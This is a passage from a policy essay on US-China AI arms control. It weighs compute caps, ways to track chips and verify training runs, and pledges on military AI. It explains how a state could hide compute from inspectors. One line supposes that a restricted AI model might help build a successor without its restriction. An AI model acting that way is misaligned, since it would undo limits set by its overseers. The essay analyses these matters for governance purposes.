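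Halting purchases is less dramatic and probably more useful, since it stops the response window from shrinking. But it is easier to reverse than it sounds, because a government can place new orders while the chip factories stay open, although the chips would take months to arrive and install. Destroying the factories and the machines inside them would remove that option for years. Neither Washington nor Beijing could promise such destruction on its own, however, because much of the supply chain is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, expects such countries to bargain hard over their own interests.

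A more inventive idea in Plan A is to put chips where the rival could get at them. China would build data centres in Canada, beside the United States, and the United States would build some in Mongolia, beside China. Each could then seize or wreck the other's chips if it caught the other cheating. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

This is attractive as a signal because it ties the sender's hands, in Quek's sense. Only a state that plans to cheat expects to lose its chips.

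The pledge would have to be enormous, however. If a country kept 60 per cent of its chips abroad and lost them all, the remaining 40 per cent could do research at about 63 per cent of the old speed, again under Gan's assumptions. Even losing 90 per cent would leave about a third. The pledge would also shrink as a share of the total as the owner bought more chips at home. If the total doubled every six months, a pledge of half a country's chips today would be about 3 per cent of its stock in two years.

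Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, when they are sovereign countries that might refuse to cooperate. Friedman also doubts, with good reason, that vulnerable data centres would make the two powers behave more calmly. A greedy state could seize the chips without waiting for a violation, and in a crisis each side might want to act before the other did. An honest but frightened state would therefore hesitate to make the pledge.

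Patell and Guest raise another difficulty, which they call power shift. A penalty that looks huge today may look trivial to a country that has just gained overwhelming power from AI. Losing a few million chips in Mongolia would not deter a government that expected its secret project to make every older chip irrelevant. They classify the related idea of escrow arrangements as speculative.

### Rating the three limits

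None of these proposals includes answers to the five questions, so the ratings below are judgements based on how each limit would work. They apply to cases where both countries accept the same limit, set well above zero.

| Question | Limit on each training run | Limit on chips in operation | Limit on chips made or bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Irreversibility | Partial at first, then weak | Weak if the chips are switched off, partial if scrapped | Partial |
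| Asymmetry | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Verifiability | Weak without inspectors | Partial | Partial |
| Consistency | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A greedy state might sign any of the three and hope to cheat, so the burden on it is only partial. If it had to comply, each would still hurt it more than an honest state would be hurt, because it needs large training runs and many chips to gain a decisive lead.

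A limit on training runs is the hardest of the three to check from outside, because a data centre that is training a model can look much like one that is serving customers. Counting chips is easier because sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and sales leave records, but smuggled chips and small sites could escape notice.

A cap on compute can affect two countries unequally, depending on how many chips each already has. An equal ceiling on chips in operation takes more from the country with the larger stock, while a freeze on purchases preserves that country's lead. If Washington proposed a freeze while it was ahead, Beijing could reasonably conclude that it was being asked to stay behind permanently.

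A cap's consistency rating depends more on the law behind it than on the type of cap. The rating would rise to strong if that law applied to military laboratories as well as companies.

A limit on training runs would work much better alongside a freeze on new chips, because the freeze would keep cheating from getting easier. To reassure China more fully, the United States would also have to accept a limit below what it could otherwise reach, or stop first. In Gan's simulation, a leading country that pauses alone for 12 months and spends the time on safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as if both countries had paused. By the end the follower has caught up, but the leader still has more compute and could use it to pull ahead again.

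A year-long American pause would be a far more persuasive signal than one company's six-week delay, because a state seeking domination would be very reluctant to let its rival catch up. The pause would also need political support in the United States, which could be hard to win because it would deliberately use up the lead that Trump refused to put at risk in May.

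## Inspection of training runs

A government that agrees to limit training has to convince its rival that the runs it declares follow the rules and that it isn't carrying out any others. American inspectors at Votkinsk could check the missiles leaving one factory but could not rule out a second factory, and AI inspectors would have much the same problem.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide each of these tasks in two, which leaves inspectors with four questions:

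- Did the declared code, data and chips really produce the declared model?
- Do the model, code and data comply with the rules?
- Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or scattered chips that could work together?

A country that wants to cheat will exploit whatever inspectors check least well. Perfect records from known data centres would be of little use if the country could train its best model in an unknown one. Developers' own declarations are only a starting point, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues about the self-reporting that American, European and Chinese rules already require.

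In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Several groups have since started very small pilot projects.

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and that three companies make the special memory the processors need. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible today, though they leave aside whether governments and companies would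 accept it.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but it has matched only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings. It used public information and looked only for large sites, so a government could do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that roughly a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

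Satellites can help find the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all of the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

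The 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the limit applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government worked to conceal them. Cheating might not require a single large site either. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will learn to spread a training run across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

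### What 10,000 missing chips could do

Suppose inspectors overlook 10,000 H100s, which is about one in every 2,000 of the world's advanced AI chips. Each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or roughly 40 per cent of its peak speed. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the missing chips could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than outsiders think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, but only about 7 per cent of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ they estimate xAI used for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Companies rarely publish these figures, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger.

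The H100 dates from 2022, however, and Nvidia's later B200 is a little over twice as fast at the same kind of arithmetic. If each chip sustains 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 B200s could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, or 16 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4.

Whether an error of this size matters depends on the limit inspectors are trying to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits that four proposed agreements would place on a single training run. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in the proposal by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another, and 10²⁷ in the remaining two.

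| Limit on one training run (operations) | Hidden H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Hidden B200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 130 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 130,000 |

A violator could reach the strictest limit with three shipping containers of H100s, which no satellite would pick out. Reaching the loosest limit would take nearly 300 megawatts of electricity and one or many sites that would be very hard to hide. A loose limit is much easier to verify than a strict one, but it restrains less, and its effect weakens each year as methods improve.

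The roughly one million chips with no traceable owner could together exceed even the loosest limit in about a month. A single cheater is unlikely to control them all, but both sides would need a much better count of chips than the public one before relying on a treaty.

### Sealed logs of what the chips did

At a declared site, inspectors know where the chips are and need to find out what they are doing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a system that would keep a log without showing its contents to the inspectors. It works in four steps:

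1. Devices on the cables copy all the data entering and leaving the data centre.
2. The devices turn each piece of data into a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the data but does not reveal what the data says.
3. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where software checks it against the rules.

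The inspectors need to check relatively few records. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. When one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of including one, however many records there are in total.

A large secret training run would be easier still to catch. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a hidden run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations would take up a tenth of the site's capacity for 100 days. If that made a tenth of the records false, 30 checks would give the same 96 per cent chance of finding one. This assumes that the log is complete and that a check would expose any false record, and both are difficult to guarantee.

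Devices at the edge of a data centre can make it hard to send the results of a secret job out over the cables, but they can't show that nobody ran one. To watch training directly, inspectors would need similar devices on the links between chips, which carry far more data. Cankaya and colleagues designed their system mainly for data centres that serve models to customers.

The system is still a design. Its inventors think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. This fits Harack and colleagues' view that separate monitoring devices could be ready much sooner than new security features inside AI chips.

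### Re-running samples of the training

A hash can show that nobody has changed a record since it was made, but the record may have been false from the start. To test it, inspectors can repeat part of the work. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training. The inspectors pick one, continue training from it with the declared code and data, and check whether they get the next saved copy. By repeating a few randomly chosen stretches, they can test a run that took months with a small fraction of the computation it used.

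The two results may differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because computers round their numbers and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few digits. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft by Cankaya, suggests that developers record the details that affect this order so that inspectors can reproduce the arithmetic exactly. It also proposes withholding the developer's claimed result from the computer that repeats the work, so that it cannot copy the answer. Detecting code and data designed to pass such a test is harder, and Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem.

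A faulty chip or a software bug can cause a mismatch even when nobody has cheated. The checks will deter nobody if the host can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if the inspectors treat every bug as a violation. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on how much more the host must reveal after a mismatch and who decides what caused it.

Re-running also cannot detect work that the developer left out of its declaration. Inspectors could measure a site's electricity use, estimate how much computation it did and compare that with the declared total. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of no more than 10 per cent error for such estimates. That would be respectable for a first device, but at a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10 per cent error equals the work of 10,000 chips. A hidden run of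 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations could fit inside that margin, so inspectors would need other checks as well as power readings.

Lucid is testing several methods together on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's experts will try to defeat the system over 18 months, and Lucid will not see their plans in advance. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results, including failures. Lucid says that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system is not good enough for a treaty.

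*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, says the firm is building a pilot that re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's review of the wider field, which Lucid cites, found good progress on the algorithms, but securing the re-running computers and installing monitoring devices were not on track. Attempts to defeat re-running systems had not begun. Governments therefore have several plausible methods but very little evidence about how well they would work against a determined opponent.

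### Visits and interviews

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count machines, trace cables and check seals, but they can't see what a working chip is computing. They can be much more certain that a chip is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when other methods leave doubts, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point and inspectors can confirm that it stays off. A total halt is therefore much easier to verify than a limit that allows some training, but it would also shut down services people use every day.

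Staff can reveal what instruments miss, including secret sites, as a defector did with the Soviet germ programme. Baker and colleagues consider confidential interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers among the methods closest to ready for use, since neither needs new technology. It is hard to predict how well they will work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, a secret project may also need fewer staff, leaving fewer people who could report it.

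### Guarantees built into the hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, which is to build monitoring into the hardware. Its system, flexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out.

Guarantee processors in many enclosures could combine their records and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with fewer than X operations", without revealing the exact number. They could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run from continuing until several governments had approved it. If anyone tried to open an enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing key, and it could be set to destroy the AI chip as well.

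This would do more than any other method, because it could prevent a violation as well as reveal one, but it is the furthest from ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security and allow only simple rules. Harack and colleagues expect that any new feature inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. Until then, a cheat could use older chips.

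### Can inspectors check a model without learning its secrets?

An inspector of a training run could obtain the model itself by copying its weights, a risk that inspections of SS-20 missiles did not carry. Training methods are almost as sensitive, since a rival that learned them could catch up faster.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build and guard together. Software that both had examined would test one country's data there and release only the result, for example, that a training run stayed below a limit. Software has an advantage over a human inspector because its designers can make sure that it keeps only what it must report.

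A small version of this already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected some code together and then ran it on data they kept private from each other. The method relies on confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that protects data while the chip is working on it. Harack thinks this protection is probably good enough for commercial models but would not count on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

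Hardware that acts as a neutral party, such as flexHEG, solves the secrecy problem only if both governments believe it is neutral. Neutrality may be impossible to establish for a complicated chip. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without changing its layout. The draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

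Cankaya proposes instead that each country trust only its own computers. For example, a Chinese device in an American data centre might send hashes to Beijing. A piece of glass fibre would split the signal so that American engineers received the same light as the Chinese inspectors. The engineers could then calculate the hashes themselves and see whether the device had sent anything extra. The two governments would need to trust only simple optical parts, which either could take apart in a laboratory.

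This looks more promising than a neutral chip for two governments that distrust each other this much. Someone would still have to guard the equipment, make sure no cable bypassed it and look for signals escaping by radio or through the power lines. The inspectors would also learn where the data centre was and how it was laid out, which could help their government attack it.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for a shared testing facility. They let a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data it used. Each proof takes a lot of computation, but checking only a random sample keeps the total down. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to prove each day, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 0.028 per cent of its model's answers broke the rules. The estimate is for a model that is small by current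 standards, and a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same result. It also covers only answers to users, and proving a whole training run would be a much larger task.

### Opening up without a treaty

A government could let its rival see information about training runs before any agreement required it. The easiest step would be to publish more about how its companies train their models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for sharing general technical figures because leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of them already, so publication would not shift the balance between the two countries. That is a good reason to publish the figures, but it also makes publication a weak signal, since a greedy state could publish them just as easily.

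Admitting foreign inspectors to a major data centre would be stronger evidence of restraint, because a state that planned a secret training run there would have to move it or give it up. But a state with a second, hidden site could open the first and lose very little. Patell and Guest worry that the gains from a decisive advantage might be so large that an aggressive state would behave well for years while it waited for one. Openness in the early years is therefore weaker evidence than a willingness to keep the inspectors in once a breakthrough looks close.

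A government could also start sealing logs now and open them later. It would send Beijing or Washington a stream of hashes from its largest data centres, which would reveal almost nothing at the time. If the two countries later signed a treaty, inspectors could choose hashes from earlier years and check what the chips had been doing. A state with something to hide would be reluctant to create a record it could not rewrite. It could still refuse to open the log, but the refusal would look suspicious. This extends Cankaya's idea, and nobody has tested whether it would reassure a rival.

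The ratings below apply the five questions to two uses of inspection: one government opening some of its sites first, and two governments checking compliance with a cap on training runs. The ratings are judgements, because the methods' designers assessed them in other ways.

| Question | Opening up first | Supporting a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Partial | Partial |
| Irreversibility | Weak | Partial |
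| Asymmetry | Partial | Weak |
| Verifiability | Partial | Partial, or strong for a loose cap once the methods work |
| Consistency | Weak, or partial if domestic law requires it | Partial |

A government can easily reverse a decision to open its training runs to inspection, because it can expel the inspectors in a day. It could also expel them under a cap, but that would warn its rival to restart training. Whether the warning came early enough would depend on the response window. The government would find it much harder to take back what inspectors had already learned, which is one reason an honest government might hesitate to admit them.

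A government that opens its sites to inspectors first gives away information and gets none in return, so the step is asymmetric. But all its chips keep running, so the step doesn't reduce what the rival fears most. Under a treaty, both sides would admit inspectors on the same terms, so any asymmetry would have to come from the cap.

Inspection is more valuable as support for a cap on training runs than as a signal on its own, because such a cap is very hard to check without it. Cheaper inspection would also help an agreement last, since in Gan's model the cost of monitoring limits how long a pause can hold. Random sampling might lower that cost at declared sites, but it would not make hidden sites cheaper to find.

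### A small first step

The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk were a good place to start because they covered one site, recorded little besides ground movement and began as an agreement between scientists. An AI version could use one small group of chips and an old model whose weights are already public, so neither country would risk exposing secrets. American and Chinese engineers would each install their own monitoring devices. One team would then train the model, sometimes breaking the rules on purpose, while the other tried to catch it. The teams would publish how often violations went undetected.

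A joint experiment would give both governments evidence they lack about error rates, without either having to rely on the other for it. Vice President JD Vance, quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, said in 2025 that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. The experiment could not settle that question, but it could show how likely each side would be to notice if the other did not pause.

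A later experiment could copy the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, which Amodo cites as an inspiration. In it, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. For AI, each country could carry out a training run whose size only it knows, let the other estimate the computation used from instrument readings, and then reveal the true figure. The gap between the two figures would show how strict a cap on computation the instruments could verify.

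There is some interest in working together on this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western scholars, discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. American companies are interested too. Amodo reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

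It is less clear who would take part for the Chinese government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes many Chinese agencies with a stake in AI but none with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. According to the roadmap, the official talks will probably produce technical channels between experts before anything like an arms control treaty. Such channels could suit a small experiment led by scientists.

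An experiment with an old model would reveal little about either government's intentions, because a greedy state could join in while giving up almost nothing. The Soviet stations were a stronger signal because they stood beside a test site that the military wanted to use again. To send a comparable signal, Washington or Beijing would have to let the other's engineers install the same instruments at a data centre where it trains its best models.

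## Giving up military uses of AI

Inspectors might one day be able to establish how a company trained a model, but that would not tell them what an army later did with it. A government could respect a cap on training, open its data centres and still use the models it already had to plan a surprise attack. Promises about military use address that fear more directly. They cover four rather different things:

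- AI in nuclear launch decisions: a person, not a machine, decides whether to fire nuclear weapons.
- Autonomous weapons: the government doesn't use weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval.
- AI-aided first strikes: the government doesn't use AI to disarm its rival in a surprise attack, for example by finding hidden missile launchers or disabling command networks.
- AI-designed weapons: the government doesn't use AI to invent new kinds of weapon, or doesn't build the ones it invents.

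Governments have said the most about nuclear launch and almost nothing about new weapons, which is nearly the opposite of what a frightened rival would want.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

American and Chinese officials discussed military AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were badly matched because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. That September, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not sign it.

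Two months later, Xi agreed to much the same thing with President Joe Biden in Lima. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes a White House statement that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". The Chinese government's own summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

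The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 sounds broader but has less substance. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise would require a human to be involved when a drone chooses which truck to hit, while the second would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had ordered the operation.

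Neither government published a text showing which version they meant. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control but did not mention military decisions. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the understanding would not slow American military AI.

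At the September 2026 summit, the United States and China took a more practical step by agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). Better communication could help if an unmanned American ship hit a Chinese patrol boat, but it would not limit either military.

Wider forums have done less to bind the strongest military powers. In late 2025 more than 150 countries backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

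### A cheap promise about nuclear launch

The nuclear promise is the clearest of these statements and probably the least revealing. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it did not come from a concern that either country was about to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). Greedy states, like security-seeking ones, don't want a software error to start a nuclear war. If 98 per cent of security-seeking states and 95 per cent of greedy ones would make the promise, an analyst who was 20 per cent confident that a rival was security-seeking should be 20.5 per cent confident after hearing it.

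The promise may even be harder for a frightened state to make than for a greedy one. A government that expects an attack on its leaders has a reason to automate retaliation, so that its missiles would launch even if nobody survived to give the order. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a partly automatic system of this kind, though officers in a bunker kept control of the last step.

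A president could also keep the final decision but rely on AI to judge whether enemy missiles were on the way, with perhaps ten minutes to respond. A promise that covered warning systems would be worth more, but inspectors could check it only by examining some of the most secret computers that either country owns.

The existing promise is still useful if it makes an accidental war less likely. But both governments want to avoid such a war whatever their aims, so the promise is little evidence of what those aims are.

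### Autonomous weapons and the Anthropic dispute

It is hard to say how much more a greedy state would lose by giving up autonomous weapons than a state that only wants security. Swarms of cheap drones could help China land an army on Taiwan or help Taiwan sink the landing ships.

"Human involvement" can also mean very little in practice. Suppose an AI system proposes 960 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift. The officer has 30 seconds for each, with no breaks, and may approve nearly all of them without a proper check. The army could still say truthfully that a person had approved every attack.

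The Chinese military's newspaper has insisted for years that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) suspects that the military may no longer be able to keep that promise.

In the United States, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a similar restriction in early 2026. The Pentagon had already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, as Patell and Guest note. It then wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. On 26 February, Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not argue that the military should never have them.

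The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to build autonomous weapons that worked without human involvement, but insisted on access to Anthropic's products for all lawful purposes. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once.

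Beijing could not learn much about American intentions from this episode, because a peaceful government might also object to letting a supplier decide what its army can do. But the episode did show that a company's terms of use only weakly restrain a government that can switch suppliers, and that officials may say they have no interest in a weapon and still refuse a contract that rules it out.

### The "dead zone" for arms control

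In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why military AI is hard to limit. They ask how easily outsiders can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

A rival can count military equipment from a distance if it looks different from the civilian version, as warships do from cargo ships. Otherwise, inspectors have to go inside, and the risk to the host depends on what else they would see there. Nuclear technology also has both military and civilian uses, but it sits in a fairly small number of dedicated plants, so international inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the host's army.

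AI does badly on both counts, which puts it in what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. A program that plans deliveries for a supermarket could also plan supplies for an invasion. Inspectors might need its code, data and usage records to tell which it was doing, and those could expose commercial secrets and weak points in the host's defences. Coe and Vaynman found a workable level of access for missile inspections, between too little and too much, but there may not be one for AI.

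Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. A crewless warship needs no cabins, so a cargo ship fitted with missiles could pass for an ordinary one. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. With AI, such conversions could take hours instead of months.

A restriction on software is even harder to monitor. An engineer could remove it in hours or days without any visible change outside the building, so the rival might not find out until an attack began.

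States can partly choose how much their civilian and military technologies overlap, though. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed space rockets and long-range missiles in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, where they could survive an attack, while the space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. These decisions had other motives, but they made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart.

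Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI systems to use separate networks and distinctive hardware, carry digital watermarks and reason in ways that auditors could follow. Companies would join partly to keep selling to governments. American chemical firms cooperated with the Chemical Weapons Convention for a similar reason, since they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets.

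However, a state that cheated would leave the watermark off. Inspectors would then have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which the watermark was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also accept that their cartel works only if any secret lead is short and brings limited advantage. If those conditions held, the United States and China would have much less to fear from each other even without the cartel.

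### Looking for the bridging units

After Gorbachev's 1988 UN speech, Western intelligence could watch for Soviet river-crossing equipment leaving Eastern Europe. A similar signal in military AI would have to involve giving up something that outsiders can see and that an attacker needs more than a defender does. The candidates below and the assessments of them are judgements based on that comparison.

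| Visible step | What a rival could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disbanding units, such as drone regiments | Empty bases and vehicles leaving | Staff and software can move to other units |
| Cancelling weapons contracts | Public notices and idle production lines | An army can use a general-purpose model without a weapons contract |
| Cutting budgets | Published American spending, but much less of China's | Secret programmes and transfers of money |
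| Withdrawing deployed weapons | Launchers, ships and aircraft on the move | The weapons can return |

Withdrawing deployed weapons is the most promising of these steps. Even if an American model could locate every mobile missile launcher in China, the United States would still need weapons that could hit the launchers before they fired. It could keep its fastest and most accurate missiles out of range, and China could verify this without inspecting the model's code. This would resemble the removal of the Pershing II, the American missile that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

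China's nearest equivalent to the Soviet bridging equipment is its fleet of landing ships and barges, because even an army of autonomous weapons would have to cross the Taiwan Strait. Moving those vessels to distant ports would probably reassure Taiwan and the United States more than any promise about the software on board.

Testing a new weapon might leave visible traces. The INF Treaty banned test flights, and a similar ban could slow AI-designed missiles, because their makers would want to fly them before relying on them. It would not stop anyone from developing a computer virus or a pathogen. Vaynman and Volpe warn that scientists could use AI drug-discovery models to design pathogens without any outward sign at the laboratory, much as a Soviet vaccine plant could hide weapons work.

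Visible withdrawals would not help much against cyberattacks either, since these can be launched from ordinary data centres. A state could protect its nuclear forces without having to trust its rival by disconnecting its nuclear command systems from outside networks.

In another chapter of the same volume, James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. An attacker could not rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and other ways to deliver its weapons. If that is right, a state gives up little by renouncing such a strike, because the strike probably would not have worked. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller points out in a third chapter. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack first. Pulling missiles back could calm that fear even if it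 was unfounded.

### Weapons that can only defend

Patell and Guest consider a more radical idea, "active shields", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987. These are weapons with built-in limits that prevent or restrict their use for attack. A missile might stay locked until its sensors confirmed that an enemy had struck first. Some nuclear weapons already have electronic locks that stop individuals from using them without authorisation, but these locks don't restrain the government that holds the codes.

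For active shields to reassure a rival, three things would have to be true:

- The rival could confirm that the locks worked and that nobody had removed them.
- The locked weapons made up most of the arsenal. A country with 1,000 missiles that locked 90 per cent of them would still have 100 free for an attack.
- Neither side could fool the sensors. The owner might fake an enemy attack to release its weapons, while the enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

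A limit based on location would be simpler than one based on who started a war, because location is much easier for a weapon to detect. Patell and Guest give the example of a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. This limit would suit air defences and coastal drones better than nuclear missiles, which could no longer be used to retaliate and so would no longer deter anyone.

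They also discuss a system that would punish its own government for striking first, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm in a military system could be disastrous, because an enemy could forge evidence of an American attack to switch off American defences just before launching its own.

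Patell and Guest present both ideas as speculative and say the technical work is still to be done. Even a partial active shield might help if it made defence likely to succeed and a first strike likely to fail.

### Rules for models and for presidents

Writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications would be much easier. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. Repeating those promises in a specification would require almost no further sacrifice, so it would be weak evidence of restraint.

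The two governments might agree on the wording and still expect opposite behaviour from the model over Taiwan. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it could argue that a model respecting Chinese sovereignty should refuse to help defend the island, but Washington would hardly accept that.

A stronger version would make every American model refuse to help threaten another country's survival, even if the president asked. Patell and Guest identify several obstacles. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. A model that won't design weapons may still do general research that weapons designers can use. It could also help build a successor without the restriction. Developers could prevent this by making each model refuse to build such a successor, but a mistake in the original rule would then be very hard to correct.

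For secret weapons programmes, Patell and Guest propose fuller reports to Congress and a public promise to use AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. They would also include the Pentagon's policy chief, who helps oversee these programmes, in talks with rival governments. A Chinese negotiator could then at least question someone who knew which programmes existed, although China still could not observe the oversight itself.

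Congressional control over the use of force is more promising in theory, but the record is discouraging. Congress considered bills to reform war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023 and enacted none of them. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need approval for its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. In extraordinary circumstances, a president can limit notice of covert operations, which could include a cyberattack, to a group of congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight. The president can also keep the wider committees uninformed beyond 180 days by telling this group that those circumstances continue. Patell and Guest suggest abolishing that extension. Beijing would learn more from seeing Congress pass such a law over a president's objections than from the law's provisions.

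### Rating the four promises

The ratings below are judgements. They assume that both countries make the same promise, without inspections or new laws. The cost ratings also assume that both countries keep it.

| Question | Nuclear launch decisions | Autonomous weapons | AI-aided first strikes | AI-designed weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Irreversibility | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
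| Asymmetry | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial |
| Verifiability | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Consistency | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |

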